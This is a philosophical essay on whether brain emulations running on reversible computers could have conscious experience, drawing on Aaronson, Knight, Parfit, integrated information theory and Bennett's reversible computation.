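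A single quantum bit shows how an outsider could be unable to give even the odds of an event. Let the bit's state be cos θ |0⟩ + sin θ |1⟩. A measurement gives 1 with probability sin² θ, so if you know that θ is 30 degrees, you know the chance of a 1 is one in four. If you don't know θ, measuring the bit won't tell you, because you get a single 0 or 1 and the original state is gone. You could estimate the odds from a thousand identical bits, but you can't make those copies from the one you have. If a brain amplified such a bit into a decision, an outsider who didn't know θ couldn't give the odds of that decision.

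The outsider could still guess, for example by treating all values of θ as equally likely. Aaronson therefore needs bits that nobody has an agreed basis for guessing. He looks for them in the starting conditions of the universe, an idea he credits to Carl Hoefer, Cristi Stoica and Alan Turing. A reader of his blog, ppnl, asked whether one could program a quantum computer to show Knightian uncertainty. Programming alone wouldn't do it, because anyone who knows the program and the machine's starting state can in principle calculate the odds of every output.

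The 2013 essay is about freedom and sets consciousness aside. In it, Aaronson warns that the puzzles about copying minds are not evidence that minds can't be copied. He linked unpredictability to experience in his 2014 talk, with much more hesitation.

### A copy on Mars and a vote among three

Suppose a company offers to email a complete description of your brain to Mars, build a copy of you there, and painlessly kill the original. Aaronson thinks you should refuse, because the copy's microscopic state would have no direct causal link to yours, and you shouldn't expect your consciousness to move to the copy. He thinks you could safely travel by spaceship or by quantum teleportation, which transfers an unknown state but destroys the original, so there are never two of you.

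Your brain's microscopic state also changes all the time on earth, and nobody concludes that you die every second. Aaronson replies that a single chain of causes connects you to your earlier selves. He adds that you can't meet those earlier selves, and that scientists can't experiment on some of them and apply the results to the rest.

The copy could have experience even if you did not survive the trip. If engineers built it from living tissue, it would amplify fluctuations of its own, and on Aaronson's view it could be conscious as somebody else. The email is a harder problem for his view. If the copy behaved just as you would have, apart from a few chance differences, then a readable description of your brain was enough to predict you, and you had a clean digital abstraction layer before you left. Aaronson accepts that his view would no longer be tenable if anyone could copy and trace a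 human brain in this way.

The computer described earlier takes a majority vote among three runs of your emulation. If each run has an independent 1 per cent chance of giving the wrong yes-or-no answer, the vote is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. The vote works because correct runs always agree, which they do because nothing unpredictable affects them. On Aaronson's condition, the three runs therefore contain no experience. To meet that condition, each run would have to amplify its own fluctuations, but then the runs would diverge and the vote would stop catching errors.

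### The transcript in the envelope

Aaronson would be troubled if other people could predict his choices, though not if God could, or a demon that knew the state of every particle. If he talked off the cuff for an hour, and an envelope sealed beforehand turned out to contain an exact transcript, he says he would question in what sense he "existed as a locus of thought".

He insists that somebody would have to perform this experiment, or convince him that it could be done. Brain scans that predict which of two buttons a person will press, with 60 per cent accuracy and a few seconds' notice, don't count. Predicting an hour of speech would be far harder. An hour contains about 9,000 words, and a machine that guessed each word with 99 per cent accuracy would get them all right less than once in 10³⁹ attempts.

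The simulated woman's operator could predict her words by running the simulation once and sealing the output in an envelope before running it again. Aaronson observed in his 2013 essay that a perfect predictor of a person would in effect contain a second copy of that person. If so, someone may already have thought the words in the envelope, and the transcript is evidence that the simulation ran earlier, not that the woman lacks experience.

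Prediction also doesn't seem to remove experience in ordinary life. A dentist knows that you will flinch when the drill touches a nerve, and it still hurts. The transcript is much more detailed than the dentist's forecast, but it is hard to see why greater detail should matter. If nobody ever opens the envelope, its contents have no effect on the speaker. So if he had no experience during that hour, the reason must be whatever made his brain predictable. Aaronson hasn't explained how having a readable layer would prevent experience, and his case for the condition is again that it would remove the puzzles.

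Aaronson's reply to Penrose requires details that nothing has recorded since the very early universe, which also has an odd result for physically identical brains. Suppose two brains are in exactly the same quantum state, but one grew naturally and engineers built the other from particles they had prepared and logged. Even if both then go through the same physical process, only the natural brain would meet the requirement. Whether anyone was in pain would therefore depend on the engineers' records, even if those records stayed in a locked drawer.

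Someone who learned that a machine had printed his speech in advance might well feel less free and less like the author of his words, but this wouldn't show that he had felt nothing while speaking.

### Alice wakes up twice

Knight wants a stronger conclusion than Aaronson's, and he wants it without assuming anything about how brains work. He first argued from two premises. *The Incompatibility of Special Relativity and Conscious State Duplication* (2025), his later journal version, splits one of them and so has three:

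1. **Supervenience.** Some physical state, S, is enough by itself to produce a given conscious state.
2. **Identity.** That conscious state belongs to a particular person, and if S develops into a state that produces another conscious state, the new one belongs to the same person.
3. **Copiability.** Someone can create S again elsewhere in space or time, without preventing other instances of S from developing.

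Suppose engineers record Alice's state, dismantle the original, and then recreate her on Earth and on Mars within a minute of each other. Light takes at least three minutes to travel between the planets, so during the first minute neither copy can affect the other, and observers moving at different speeds may disagree about which one woke first. One copy sees a hospital ceiling, while the other sees red rock. If each of them is Alice, as the first two premises imply, what does Alice see?

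Knight considers whether a person who has been copied would experience what neither copy sees, what both see or what just one sees, and rejects all three possibilities. Neither is ruled out because each copy alone would be enough to give her an experience, and the other copy is too far away to interfere. Both is ruled out because what the copy on earth experiences depends only on what happens on earth. Just one is ruled out because nothing could determine which. The order in which the copies woke can't decide it if there is no fact about which woke first, and no signal could arrive in time to switch the other one off. Knight concludes that the premises contradict one another.

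He extends this to copies made one after the other, which covers replays. The operator starts Alice from S on Monday and again on Tuesday, with different inputs. Knight says that both runs begin with the same feeling of "now", so Alice experiences them as simultaneous. If she experiences both, what she feels on Monday depends partly on what the operator does on Tuesday. If she experiences only one, what she feels on Monday still depends on whether Tuesday's run takes place. He thinks the only way to avoid this is for her to have no experience until nobody can make any more copies.

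If someone could run a conscious process backwards to its starting state, they could restart it with different inputs. That would repeat the conscious state, which Knight has ruled out, so a conscious process must be irreversible. He suggests that light escaping into space might make it irreversible, which is close to Aaronson's position, though Knight reaches it by a different argument. Because anyone can copy or restart a program, he inferred in 2020 that computer consciousness is probably impossible.

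### The premise about identity

The replay case is the weaker half of the argument. Two experiences that both feel like "now" needn't happen at the same time, just as two stopwatches that both read zero needn't have started at the same moment. Without the assumption that the experiences are simultaneous, nothing that happens on Monday depends on what happens on Tuesday.

Knight also concedes that no contradiction arises if the copies never diverge. Two runs of one program with the same inputs do not diverge, so no contradiction arises when an operator rewinds the simulated woman and replays her hour exactly, or uncomputes it and computes it again. The argument applies only if someone could give the second run a different letter.

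The case of Earth and Mars depends on Identity. If the women on Earth and Mars are both Alice, then they are the same person, and after a minute this one person both sees a ceiling and doesn't. That is a contradiction even without relativity, which Knight himself says the argument doesn't strictly need. The argument is really about what philosophers call fission, the old problem of what happens to a person's identity when they divide into two.

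One answer, which Derek Parfit made famous, is that strict identity doesn't survive the division. Both women remember Alice's life and carry on her plans, but neither is identical with her, because one thing can't be identical with two. Similarly, if two editors each revise a copy of a draft, both versions continue the draft, and this doesn't show that drafts can't be copied. On this answer, "Alice sees both" means that Alice has two successors, one who sees a ceiling and one who sees a desert. Knight's point about distance rules out a single mind that sees both at once, but not two successors.

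Knight objects that arguments like Parfit's are circular because they assume that brains can be copied, which is what he denies. But his own proof also assumes copying, to derive a contradiction. Someone who accepts that assumption for the sake of argument may then ask which premise to give up, and Identity is the obvious candidate.

One of his three defences of Identity is that science depends on it, since a scientist who couldn't expect to be the same person throughout an experiment would have no reason to trust the result. But laboratories hand experiments from one shift to the next without harm. Science depends instead on reliable memory and records, which both of Alice's successors would have.

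Another defence appeals to what everyone believes. Knight imagines a travel agent who offers you a week in Tahiti for $10,000. For $6,000, an exact copy of you will have the holiday while you lie under anaesthetic, and for $2,000 a merely good copy will. You would ask which holiday you would experience yourself, and this shows that you believe in a lasting self. Knight adds that life confirms the belief thousands of times a day, as when you decide to eat an apple and then find yourself tasting it. But nobody has had such an experience after being copied, so everyday experience fits equally well with the idea that identity can never branch and the idea that it holds until somebody branches it. Knight also says that no experiment could falsify lasting identity, in which case everyday experience can't confirm it either.

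His last defence is that the issue is a "red herring". He argues that if there is no lasting identity, no physical copy could produce *your* conscious states, so they still can't be copied. This follows only because he defines a conscious state partly by who has it, and the woman on Mars may still see red rock regardless of who she is.

By 2025 Knight had largely accepted this point. He now concludes that either people have no lasting identity or their conscious states can't be copied, and he allows that a computer might produce consciousness that lacks a lasting identity. The lack of a lasting identity may matter a great deal to someone who hopes to survive by being uploaded, but it gives no reason to think the simulated woman wasn't upset by her letter.

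### Two experiences or one

If identical runs are possible, how many experiences do they contain? Resuna, a reader of Aaronson's blog, asked whether one consciousness dies N times if you run the same mind N times from the same starting state, so that it always reaches the same end.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Quantity of Experience* (2006) that two brains in identical states have two experiences. As part of his argument, he considers a universe so large that every possible human experience already occurs somewhere in it. If identical experiences were a single experience, torturing someone would add no suffering to such a universe, because the same suffering would exist anyway. Arnold Zuboff, whom Knight quotes, takes the opposite view, that it would be one and the same experience wherever and whenever it occurred. The consequence Bostrom describes is hard to accept, but that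 does not prove Zuboff's view false.

| View | Three identical runs | After one run receives a different letter |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's condition, on ordinary chips | No experience | No experience |
| Each run has its own experience | Three | Three |
| Identical runs share one experience | One | Two |

This dispute is about whether copying produces more than one experience or leaves just one, and both sides agree that there is at least one. Neither position gives any reason to think that copying removes experience, so anyone who claims that it does needs a separate argument, such as Aaronson's about the readable layer.

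Experiences are difficult to count when the runs are not fully independent. If the machine takes its vote after every step and overwrites any run that disagrees, it might contain three computations, or one computation with redundant parts. Aaronson raises the same doubt about the brain, whose redundancy might be producing several copies of you right now. Bostrom concludes that when parts are unreliable or only partly separate, the number of experiences may not be a whole number.

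### What the emulation would tell us

An emulation of someone interested in consciousness would say that it had experiences, and might write papers about consciousness. A commenter on Aaronson's talk, who signed as N, thought this refuted Aaronson's view. If the emulation says these things without having any experience, then a person's reasons for claiming to be conscious have no causal connection with being conscious.

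Aaronson's reply begins with a simple chatbot like ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned people's remarks into questions. Anyone could make it claim to be conscious, but nobody would conclude anything about human beings from that. We can expose such a program by asking whether Mount Everest is bigger than a shoebox. A full emulation would pass every such test, but he says you could unmask it by running a second copy of its code on another computer. Given the same questions and random numbers, the second copy gives exactly the same answers, and you can use a dump of its memory to trace how it produced each one. He compares this to cryptography, where some methods work only if you can read an opponent's code rather than just question the opponent.

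The second copy does show that the answers come from a mechanism that an outsider can repeat. But N's objection was about what causes the answers, and the memory dump supports N on this point. A dump of the chatbot's memory would reveal a stored sentence triggered by a keyword, while a dump of the emulation's would reveal a counterpart of every process that leads a human to say "I am conscious", including attention, memory and whatever we do when we notice our own feelings. If those processes explain the emulation's words, they seem to explain ours too.

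Mitchell Porter, another commenter, thought that N had made a mistake. Porter argued that if somebody simulated a burning building and pumped out real smoke to match, it wouldn't follow that fire has nothing to do with smoke. Consciousness might likewise cause our reports when it is present, even if something else could produce the same reports without it. This is a fair point about smoke machines, which work quite differently from fires, but an emulation reproduces the steps in the brain that lead to the report. Porter's comparison helps only if consciousness acts below the level that the emulation copies.

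Aaronson's view does locate something at that level, namely the fluctuations that a brain amplifies and that no readable description contains. N's objection stands unless these fluctuations shape what people say about their experience, in which case an emulation without them should eventually talk differently. The view is therefore right only if brains lack a readable layer, which is a question for neuroscience, and this lack has some bearing on experience. Evidence that nobody could ever copy a brain would support only the first claim. Aaronson points out that we have no acquaintance with copyable minds, but this doesn't show that copyability matters to experience, since we also have no acquaintance with minds that don't eat.

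He returned to the contrast between people and programs in a 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*. Anyone who has an AI model's code can copy it, rewind it and ask for a different answer, whereas a person's choices happen only once. He suggested this might be a reason to give human choices and creations a special value. Someone could accept that reason and still believe the AI model has experiences.

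## The view that a reversible computation can support experience

If running the right program is enough for experience, it is hard to see how reversibility could take the experience away, because Bennett's method turns any program into a reversible one. The functionalist argument has three premises:

1. There is some program such that any physical system that runs it has experience.
2. Every program has a reversible version with the same inputs, outputs and intermediate steps.
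3. A machine that runs the reversible version also runs the original program.

It follows that a reversible computation can have experience.

Bennett proved premise 2. His machine splits each step of the original machine in two and records a history. If you ignore the history, its working tape matches the original machine's tape after every second step. This step-by-step match matters because two programs can give the same answers in very different ways, and many functionalists think that a mind depends on how it produces its answers.

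Premise 3 depends on what counts as running a program. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, set two conditions. First, the machine's physical states must match the program's states so that the transitions agree for every input the program covers, not just for one recorded run. Second, those states must be real divisions within the machine that affect what it does next, not groupings imposed by an observer. Bennett's machine seems to meet both conditions on its forward run. If someone changes a symbol on the working tape halfway through, the machine carries on as the original machine would from the altered tape, and it doesn't read the history until it starts to run backwards.

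A reversible machine keeps everything, but a person simulated on it can still forget things, as people do. The simulated woman can forget where she put the teapot while the machine still holds the bits, because the machine's history isn't part of her memory. She can't consult that history, any more than you can recover a forgotten memory from the air your brain has warmed.

Most opponents deny premise 1. Aaronson explores the view that running the right program isn't enough, because a conscious system must also take part in the arrow of time. He isn't convinced of this view. Andrew Knight's 2020 argument from copying also counts against premise 1. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, argue that experience depends on a machine's physical causal structure, which can differ between two machines that do the same things.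 Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, suspects that experience depends on physical details of brain activity that computers lack. The last two objections apply equally to ordinary and reversible emulations.

The argument shows that if an ordinary emulation has experience simply because of the program it runs, then its reversible version has experience too. It does not support premise 1.

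Daniel Freeman, the commenter who preferred a scale of consciousness to a sharp line, described to Aaronson a large, perfectly isolated quantum computer that simulates two copies of Freeman having a conversation. He couldn't see how a copy's experience of talking would differ from his own. Yet he agreed with Aaronson that running a torture simulation on such a machine would be no worse than writing down the simulation's starting conditions. These views are hard to reconcile, because if the simulated conversation feels like a conversation, the simulated torture presumably feels like torture.

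### Brains obey reversible laws too

The known microscopic laws are themselves reversible for any closed system. A brain on its own is not a closed system, but a brain together with the blood, air and light around it comes close, and everything in that larger system could in principle run backwards. If belonging to a reversible process ruled out experience, nobody would have any. (This argument would fail if measurements physically collapsed quantum states, as some physicists propose, because a collapse has no inverse.)

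Aaronson answers that light carrying traces of our actions escapes beyond a cosmic horizon. That may distinguish us from a sealed computer, but only by where the discarded information ends up. A brain passes it to the surroundings as heat and a reversible computer passes it to a history tape, so the information survives in both cases. An opponent therefore has to claim that a mind must put its discarded information where nobody could ever get it back. This is a much stranger requirement than destroying information, because where the information later goes makes no difference to what happens in the brain, or on the working tape, while the person is reading her letter.

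### Replacing one gate at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers has a well-known argument for premise 1. He imagines surgeons replacing your neurons one by one with chips that do exactly the same job, so your behavior stays the same. If your experience were fading, you would presumably notice and say so, which would be a change in behavior. Chalmers concludes that your experience would remain.

One can adapt Chalmers's argument about neurons and chips to reversible gates. Start with an emulation on an ordinary computer, and suppose that the simulated woman has experience. An engineer replaces one AND gate with a Toffoli gate whose third input is a fresh 0. The third output goes where the AND gate's output went. The other two outputs are waste and go to a storage bank that no other part of the computer reads. The rest of the computer receives the same signals as before. The engineer then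 replaces the next gate and continues in the same way until no operation overwrites data. The machine is then logically reversible, and the woman still says that the letter upset her.

At the rate assumed earlier, 10¹⁸ erased bits a second, an hour of computation would require a storage bank of at least 3.6 × 10²¹ bits, or about 450 million terabytes. Bennett's segmented method needs less storage, but it has to run that computation more than once.

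It is easier to believe that the woman's experience never faded than that it disappeared during the process. If it disappeared all at once, a single gate, no different from billions of others, determined whether she had any experience. If it faded slowly, then for part of the process she was saying that she was as upset as ever when she was hardly upset at all.

The engineer could also add a switch that sends the waste bits either to the storage bank or to a circuit that erases them and gives off heat. If experience required irreversible records and the emulation met every other requirement, flicking this switch would turn the woman's experience on and off mid-sentence, even though the switch changes nothing that affects her.

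Godfrey-Smith objects to the original argument because no chip does exactly the same job as a neuron. A replacement might act a millisecond late, or a hand might end up a millimetre from where it would have been. These differences would grow as the surgeons replaced more neurons, so we have no reason to assume that experience stays the same. This is a good objection to replacing neurons, because their exact timing matters to the brain. Exact timing matters much less in a clocked computer, where a slightly slower gate still delivers the same bit at the same step if it settles before the next tick.

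The adapted argument has a weaker starting point because, on the view Aaronson explores, the ordinary emulation has no experience that could fade. The argument works only against someone who thinks ordinary emulations can be conscious but reversible ones cannot. It also assumes that the woman would notice if her experience faded. If noticing is just more processing, she could have no feelings and still report them in a way that passes every functional test.

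### How much difference a state makes

Some theories tie consciousness to a system's causal structure, meaning how its states and parts affect one another. A reversible machine gets the highest possible score on one measure of causal influence, even though it can undo everything it does.

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, explains this measure, called effective information. You set a system to each of its possible states with equal probability and let it take one step. Effective information is the number of bits that the new state then carries about the state you chose. If the system is deterministic, the formula is

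EI = −Σ qⱼ log₂ qⱼ,

where qⱼ is the fraction of starting states that lead to state j. For a system of two bits, and so four states, a one-to-one map makes each q equal to 1/4. Each term contributes 1/4 × 2 = 0.5, which gives 2 bits in total. If all four states lead to the same one, the only non-zero q is 1, whose logarithm is 0, and the score is 0.

| What one step does to the four states | Fractions q | Effective information |
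|---|---|---|
| 00→10, 01→00, 10→11, 11→01 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2 bits |
| 00 and 01→00, 10 and 11→11 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 11→10, the rest→00 (an AND) | 3/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits |
| All four→00 | 1 | 0 bits |

*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) gives the upper limit for N states as log₂ N, which is 2 bits here. The AND map falls short by 1.19 bits, the same amount an AND gate loses. Hoel calls this kind of shortfall degeneracy, and *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) describes it as the information a single step would lose if the system ran in reverse. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2024) explicitly connect this to reversible computing in *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD*. They prove that a system is reversible in their sense only if each state has exactly one successor and one predecessor, and such systems have the greatest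 effective information.

The map in the last row erases a memory. This is the most irreversible operation a computer performs, and afterward the earlier state no longer affects the machine.

Random noise lowers the score as well. If each of the four states leads to all four with equal probability, the effective information is again 0. The measure therefore conflicts with Aaronson's proposal, in which a conscious brain amplifies microscopic fluctuations. In any description of the brain that omits these fluctuations, their effects look like noise and reduce the effective information.

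A lossy system can be reversible when described on a larger scale. Hoel's example is a system of six connected AND gates, which has only 2.43 bits of effective information out of a possible 6. Grouping the system's states suitably gives a larger-scale description with eight states that follow one another one-to-one, and this description has 3 bits. Zhang and colleagues describe the search for such groupings as a search for nearly reversible behaviour on the larger scale. So if experience belonged to the scale with the most effective information, reversibility would count in favour of experience.

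Effective information is a poor guide to experience by itself. A memory that never changes gets the maximum score, because each of its states leads only to itself, which makes the mapping one-to-one. The measure shows that reversible systems have plenty of causal influence, but not which systems with causal influence have experience.

### Why integrated information theory judges the hardware

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, proposes criteria for which systems have experience. According to *Consciousness and AI* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the theory holds that consciousness depends on properties that are neither computational nor distinctively biological. It identifies an experience with the cause-and-effect structure of a physical system's influence on itself. Its main quantity, Φ, measures the amount of this structure in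 units called ibits. A system counts as a single conscious entity only if it is irreducible, meaning that any division into parts would change how it affects itself.

Like effective information, Φ tends to be lower when a system is noisy or when many of its states lead to the same one. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) includes an example directly relevant to reversible machines, though the paper uses it for a different purpose. Three devices each count coins at a tollbooth and open the gate after the eighth. Each has three binary units and goes through the same cycle of eight states as the coins arrive. Every state in the cycle has one successor and one predecessor, so all three devices are reversible, and each has the maximum effective information for eight states, 3 bits.

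| Coin counter | Φ |
|---|---|
| First wiring | 21.01 ibits |
| Second wiring | 3.64 ibits |
| Third wiring, in which one unit drives the other two | No single entity; splits into two small ones |

The theory therefore allows a reversible device to have some experience, though very little. The three counters differ in how their units act on one another. The theory gives a score of zero to any system whose connections run only one way, so the third counter as a whole scores zero.

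This emphasis on wiring is also why the theory doesn't take the program into account. Φ is calculated from how each physical unit would respond if the others were in different states. A simulated neuron is a set of numbers in memory, not a physical unit. A small number of processor circuits fetch those numbers, update them and put them back, then do the same for the next neuron. *Consciousness* (2014), a defence of the theory, compares this to a simulation of a giant star, which doesn't bend the space around the computer.

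Findlay and colleagues tested the point on small logic circuits. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes an example in which a simple computer of 117 gates simulates a four-gate system and does everything that system does. The computer as a whole is completely reducible, breaking up into small pieces whose causal structure would be the same whatever the computer was simulating. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives values of 391.25 ibits for the four-gate system and less than 6 for the computer.

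Chalmers has questioned this reasoning. The theory tells us to search all possible groupings of a system's parts and keep the one with the highest score, so he suggests that some grouping of the computer's parts might match the simulated brain. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) replies on the theory's behalf that a virtual implementation isn't enough, because the full set of causes and effects matters and even inactive elements contribute to it. A grouping that follows the program through one run may not behave like a set of neurons when someone disturbs the parts individually. This reply is reasonable for the computers the theory's defenders have analysed, but it doesn't settle the question for every machine that could run the program.

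On this theory, the simulated woman is unlikely to have experience on any ordinary processor, and reversible gates wouldn't change that if the processor kept the same general design. But if engineers built physical units that affected one another as her neurons do, making the units reversible would not rule out experience. A bank that stored their waste bits would receive signals but send none back during the forward run, so it would fall outside the conscious system. Premise 1 is therefore false on this theory, but some reversible systems can still have experience.

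Functionalists reply that although a simulated star has no gravity, a simulated calculator does add, and the comparison with a star doesn't show which of the two consciousness resembles. Kanai and Ma conclude that anyone who denies that a simulation has experience must name a relevant structure it lacks. Integrated information theory specifies one, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* adds that different materials could in principle share it, so the dispute is over which kind of organisation matters.

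The theory's choice creates a difficulty, since two systems could report the same feelings for the same functional reasons and only one be right. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) illustrates this with gradual replacement. The theory implies that if engineers slowly turned a brain into a digital simulation of itself, its experience would disappear even though its behaviour never changed.

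### Lookup tables and programs that nobody runs

Aaronson thinks premise 1 seems obvious until someone asks what counts as running the program. Suppose a table listed your brain's response to every possible sequence of stimuli. Even if you received only one bit of input per second, a table covering one hour would need more than 10¹⁰⁸³ entries, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Would the table have your experience? If so, does someone have to look things up in it, or is it enough for the table to exist?

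Aaronson calls this the "Tegmarkian slippery slope", after the physicist Max Tegmark, who asks why a simulation has to exist physically at all. Taken to its extreme, this reasoning implies that a description of your life somewhere in the digits of π would be as good as living it. Most people reject that conclusion and say that a program has to run on something physical. Aaronson then asks why people who accept this physical requirement shouldn't also accept that a mind must take part in the arrow of time.

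Functionalists can use a much higher level of description. Kanai and Ma earlier defined a system's states by its responses to all possible future inputs, which made a complete lookup table equivalent to the brain it copied. They now think an equivalent system must also match the brain's internal mechanisms, so that disturbing one part has the corresponding effects on the others.

| Candidate | Goes through the steps? | Would respond correctly to other inputs? | Has matching internal mechanisms? |
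|---|---|---|---|
| Program that nobody runs | No | No | No |
| Recording of one run | Yes, in one fixed order | No | No |
| Complete lookup table in use | No | Yes | No |
| Ordinary emulation, if detailed enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its reversible version, on the forward run | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A reversible emulation meets each of these conditions if the ordinary one does, so doubts about lookup tables and unused programs give no reason to reject the reversible one in particular. Aaronson's question also has an answer. A program that nobody runs causes nothing, so requiring a physical run amounts to requiring a causal process. A reversible run is already a causal process, so anyone who also requires irreversibility needs a separate argument for it.

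If experience requires running the program, it can depend on parts that do nothing. The philosopher Tim Maudlin brought out this awkward consequence of the second condition in 1989 with an imaginary machine called Olympia. Olympia goes through the motions of a single run by following a fixed sequence, and spare machinery attached to it would take over if the input were different. Olympia runs the program when the spare machinery is connected and only replays a recording when it is disconnected, even though that machinery never moves in either case.

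This is uncomfortably close to the complaint about Aaronson's mirrors, where experience depended on a reversal that nobody carried out. Proponents of integrated information theory openly accept that inactive parts can affect experience. In one of their examples, a network of five units has a Φ of 10.79 ibits, and slightly more when one unit is off but still able to switch on. Permanently disabling that unit reduces Φ to 3.31, although the unit is off in both cases. Functionalists can say that spare machinery at least affects what the system can do now, whereas a distant mirror affects only what might happen to its traces later. That difference is real, but it doesn't make the Olympia case less strange.

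### Other reasons why a program may not be enough

Godfrey-Smith offers a more specific reason for doubting premise 1. Neurons send one another electrical spikes, and most computer models of the brain focus on these. Brains also have slower, large-scale electrical oscillations, which involve ions moving back and forth across cell membranes without setting off a spike. The fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen thinks spikes and oscillations affect each other. Oscillations make some spikes more likely and suppress others, and a neuron can belong to different groups depending on when it fires. Godfrey-Smith bets that experience depends on the combination of spikes and oscillations.

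A computer can represent an oscillation by writing a series of values to memory, but he thinks that to have experience, the machine would need some version of the oscillation itself, with the right physical relations between its parts. He claims only that the usual reasons for thinking experience can exist in other materials are weak, not that he has shown it can't. If he is right, an emulation on a standard computer probably has no experience like ours, because it lacks this physical process whether or not the computer is reversible.

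*Life as Plasmas* (2026) presents an objection that bears more directly on reversibility. Its account requires a physical substrate that maintains itself against dissipation, the tendency of organised energy to spread out and be lost. Ideal reversible hardware dissipates nothing, so it has no dissipation to maintain itself against. The account also treats noise as useful, because it keeps pushing the parts of a physical substrate into neighbouring states and so tests how they would respond, while a digital machine may never use most of its possible responses.

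Real hardware only approaches the reversible ideal, so a nearly reversible computer would still need upkeep and error correction. But this upkeep would happen below the level of the program, so a defender of this account could fairly say that the simulated woman was not maintaining herself. The defender would still have to explain why a system must be at risk of decay to feel anything. Perhaps fear and hunger depend on having a body that can fail, but it is less clear why seeing the colour of a teapot should.

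### How long a reversible mind could last

Some physicists have treated reversible computation as a way for conscious life to survive. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (1999), Krauss and Starkman asked whether life could continue for ever in an expanding universe, where any civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy. They built on work by the physicist Freeman Dyson, who supposed that a creature could live at a lower temperature and think more slowly. At half the temperature, it would have half as many thoughts per second and use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half as much energy. But a universe with a positive cosmological constant has a minimum temperature, which limits these savings.

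If consciousness is computation, reversible computing seems to offer a way round the limit. A computer in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature can produce arbitrarily little heat per step if it runs slowly enough. Krauss and Starkman nevertheless concluded that conscious life can't last for ever. The computer eventually loses contact with the background radiation, and its computation then stops being reversible. A civilisation also has only finitely many particles to build a memory from. Once the memory is full, the civilisation must erase something before it can record a new observation or begin a new calculation, and erasing uses energy.

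A mind that observed nothing new could avoid erasure by moving the same data around. Krauss and Starkman allowed that this might be an existence, "even nirvana", but didn't think it sensible to call it life. The mathematics of reversible machines supports their description. A closed, deterministic machine with N possible states, each with exactly one predecessor, must return to its starting state within N steps and then repeat itself. N is finite but can be huge, since even 300 bits have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states.

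Their result limits how much new experience a reversible mind could have, and it assumes that computation can be conscious. It does not rule out a single hour of experience. The simulated woman needs only enough blank memory to read her letter and make her tea without erasing anything.

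## Whether the backward run contains an experience

Suppose functionalists are right, and the simulated woman is upset by her letter while the program runs forwards. When the operator undoes the hour, her simulated brain passes through the same states in the opposite order. Aaronson considered whether she would then have the same experience again, an experience reversed in time, or no experience. The condition he explored implies that she has none, whether the program runs forwards or backwards.

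Functionalism alone doesn't settle whether the backward run contains an experience. The functionalist argument from Bennett's machine covers only the forward run, because that is when the machine goes through the steps of the original program.

### Three bits, there and back

In a simplified example, the woman's memory has only three bits, all starting at 0. The news bit will record that the letter is bad, the mood bit that she is upset, and the tea bit that she has decided to make tea. A separate bit outside her memory stands for the letter, and is 1 because the news is bad. Each step adds one bit to another without carrying. Adding the same bit twice restores the original value, so the operator can run the steps backwards by repeating them in the opposite order.

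| Clock | Step | News, mood, tea | What the memory is a record of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 0, 0, 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Add letter to news | 1, 0, 0 | The news |
| 2 | Add news to mood | 1, 1, 0 | The news and her becoming upset |
| 3 | Add mood to tea | 1, 1, 1 | The news, her becoming upset and her decision |
| 4 | Add mood to tea | 1, 1, 0 | The news and her becoming upset |
| 5 | Add news to mood | 1, 0, 0 | The news |
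| 6 | Add letter to news | 0, 0, 0 | Nothing |

The memory holds the same bits at clock 4 as at clock 2, in both cases because of what happened at clocks 1 and 2. But by clock 4 it has lost all record of her decision, the most recent event in her life. Unlike an ordinary memory, which adds recent events to what it already holds, this one loses the most recent events first.

Someone who knows the program could also use the bits at clock 4 to predict what will happen at clocks 5 and 6, but that doesn't make the bits a record of the future. If somebody swaps the letter for a cheerful one just after clock 4, the last step adds 0 instead of 1, and the memory ends at 1, 0, 0 instead of going blank. The prediction is then wrong, even though the bits at clock 4 correctly recorded what the letter said at clock 1.

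Inside Science describes a physical version of this. Particles pass one at a time between a full chamber and a nearly empty one, turning a rotor that keeps a record. The record shows how the particles were arranged at any time in the past. If every particle reversed its motion exactly, the record would also match what was about to happen, but nudging a single particle could spoil the match.

Interfering with the woman's memory changes what comes later in her story on the forward run, but what comes earlier on the backward run. If someone flips the mood bit to 0 at clock 4, during the backward run, the next step turns it back to 1. The memory then ends at 0, 1, 0, which means she is upset before any letter has arrived.

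The news bit also has the opposite effect in the backward run. It makes her upset at clock 2 and stops her being upset at clock 5. Functionalists identify a mental state largely by its causes and effects, so they can't assume that the states of the backward run are the same mental states. The backward run executes the inverse of her program, and someone who believes that her program is enough for experience needn't believe anything about its inverse.

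### The same again

Lee Corbin raised the question on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, thirteen years before Aaronson's talk. *Reversible Computation and Experience* (2001) argued that a conscious Turing machine would be just as conscious while it "un-calculated" an experience as while it calculated it. Bennett had shown that any computation can run reversibly. Corbin wrote that un-calculating is exactly what would happen if the arrow of time were reversed, and that nobody has a vantage point from which to say which way time is going. Corbin concluded that un-experiencing something would be just as much fun as experiencing it, but wasn't completely sure.

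Considering a single moment can strengthen his case. At clock 4 the woman is upset about the news and has no memory of deciding to make tea, just as at clock 2. If her feelings at a moment depend only on the state of her simulated brain at that moment, she feels the same at both. The order in which the operator produces the moments then makes no difference to how she feels at any of them.

Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: Reversible Computation and Experience*, noted that Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* has a similar idea. A simulated man called Paul counts "One. Two. Three" while a computer works through ten seconds of his life in reverse order. From his point of view, the numbers go up as usual. He would like to watch a real vase smash on a screen and see the scene run backwards, but he realises that this can't work because the computer calculates his last brain state first, and that state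 can't include a memory of a real vase that nobody has smashed yet.

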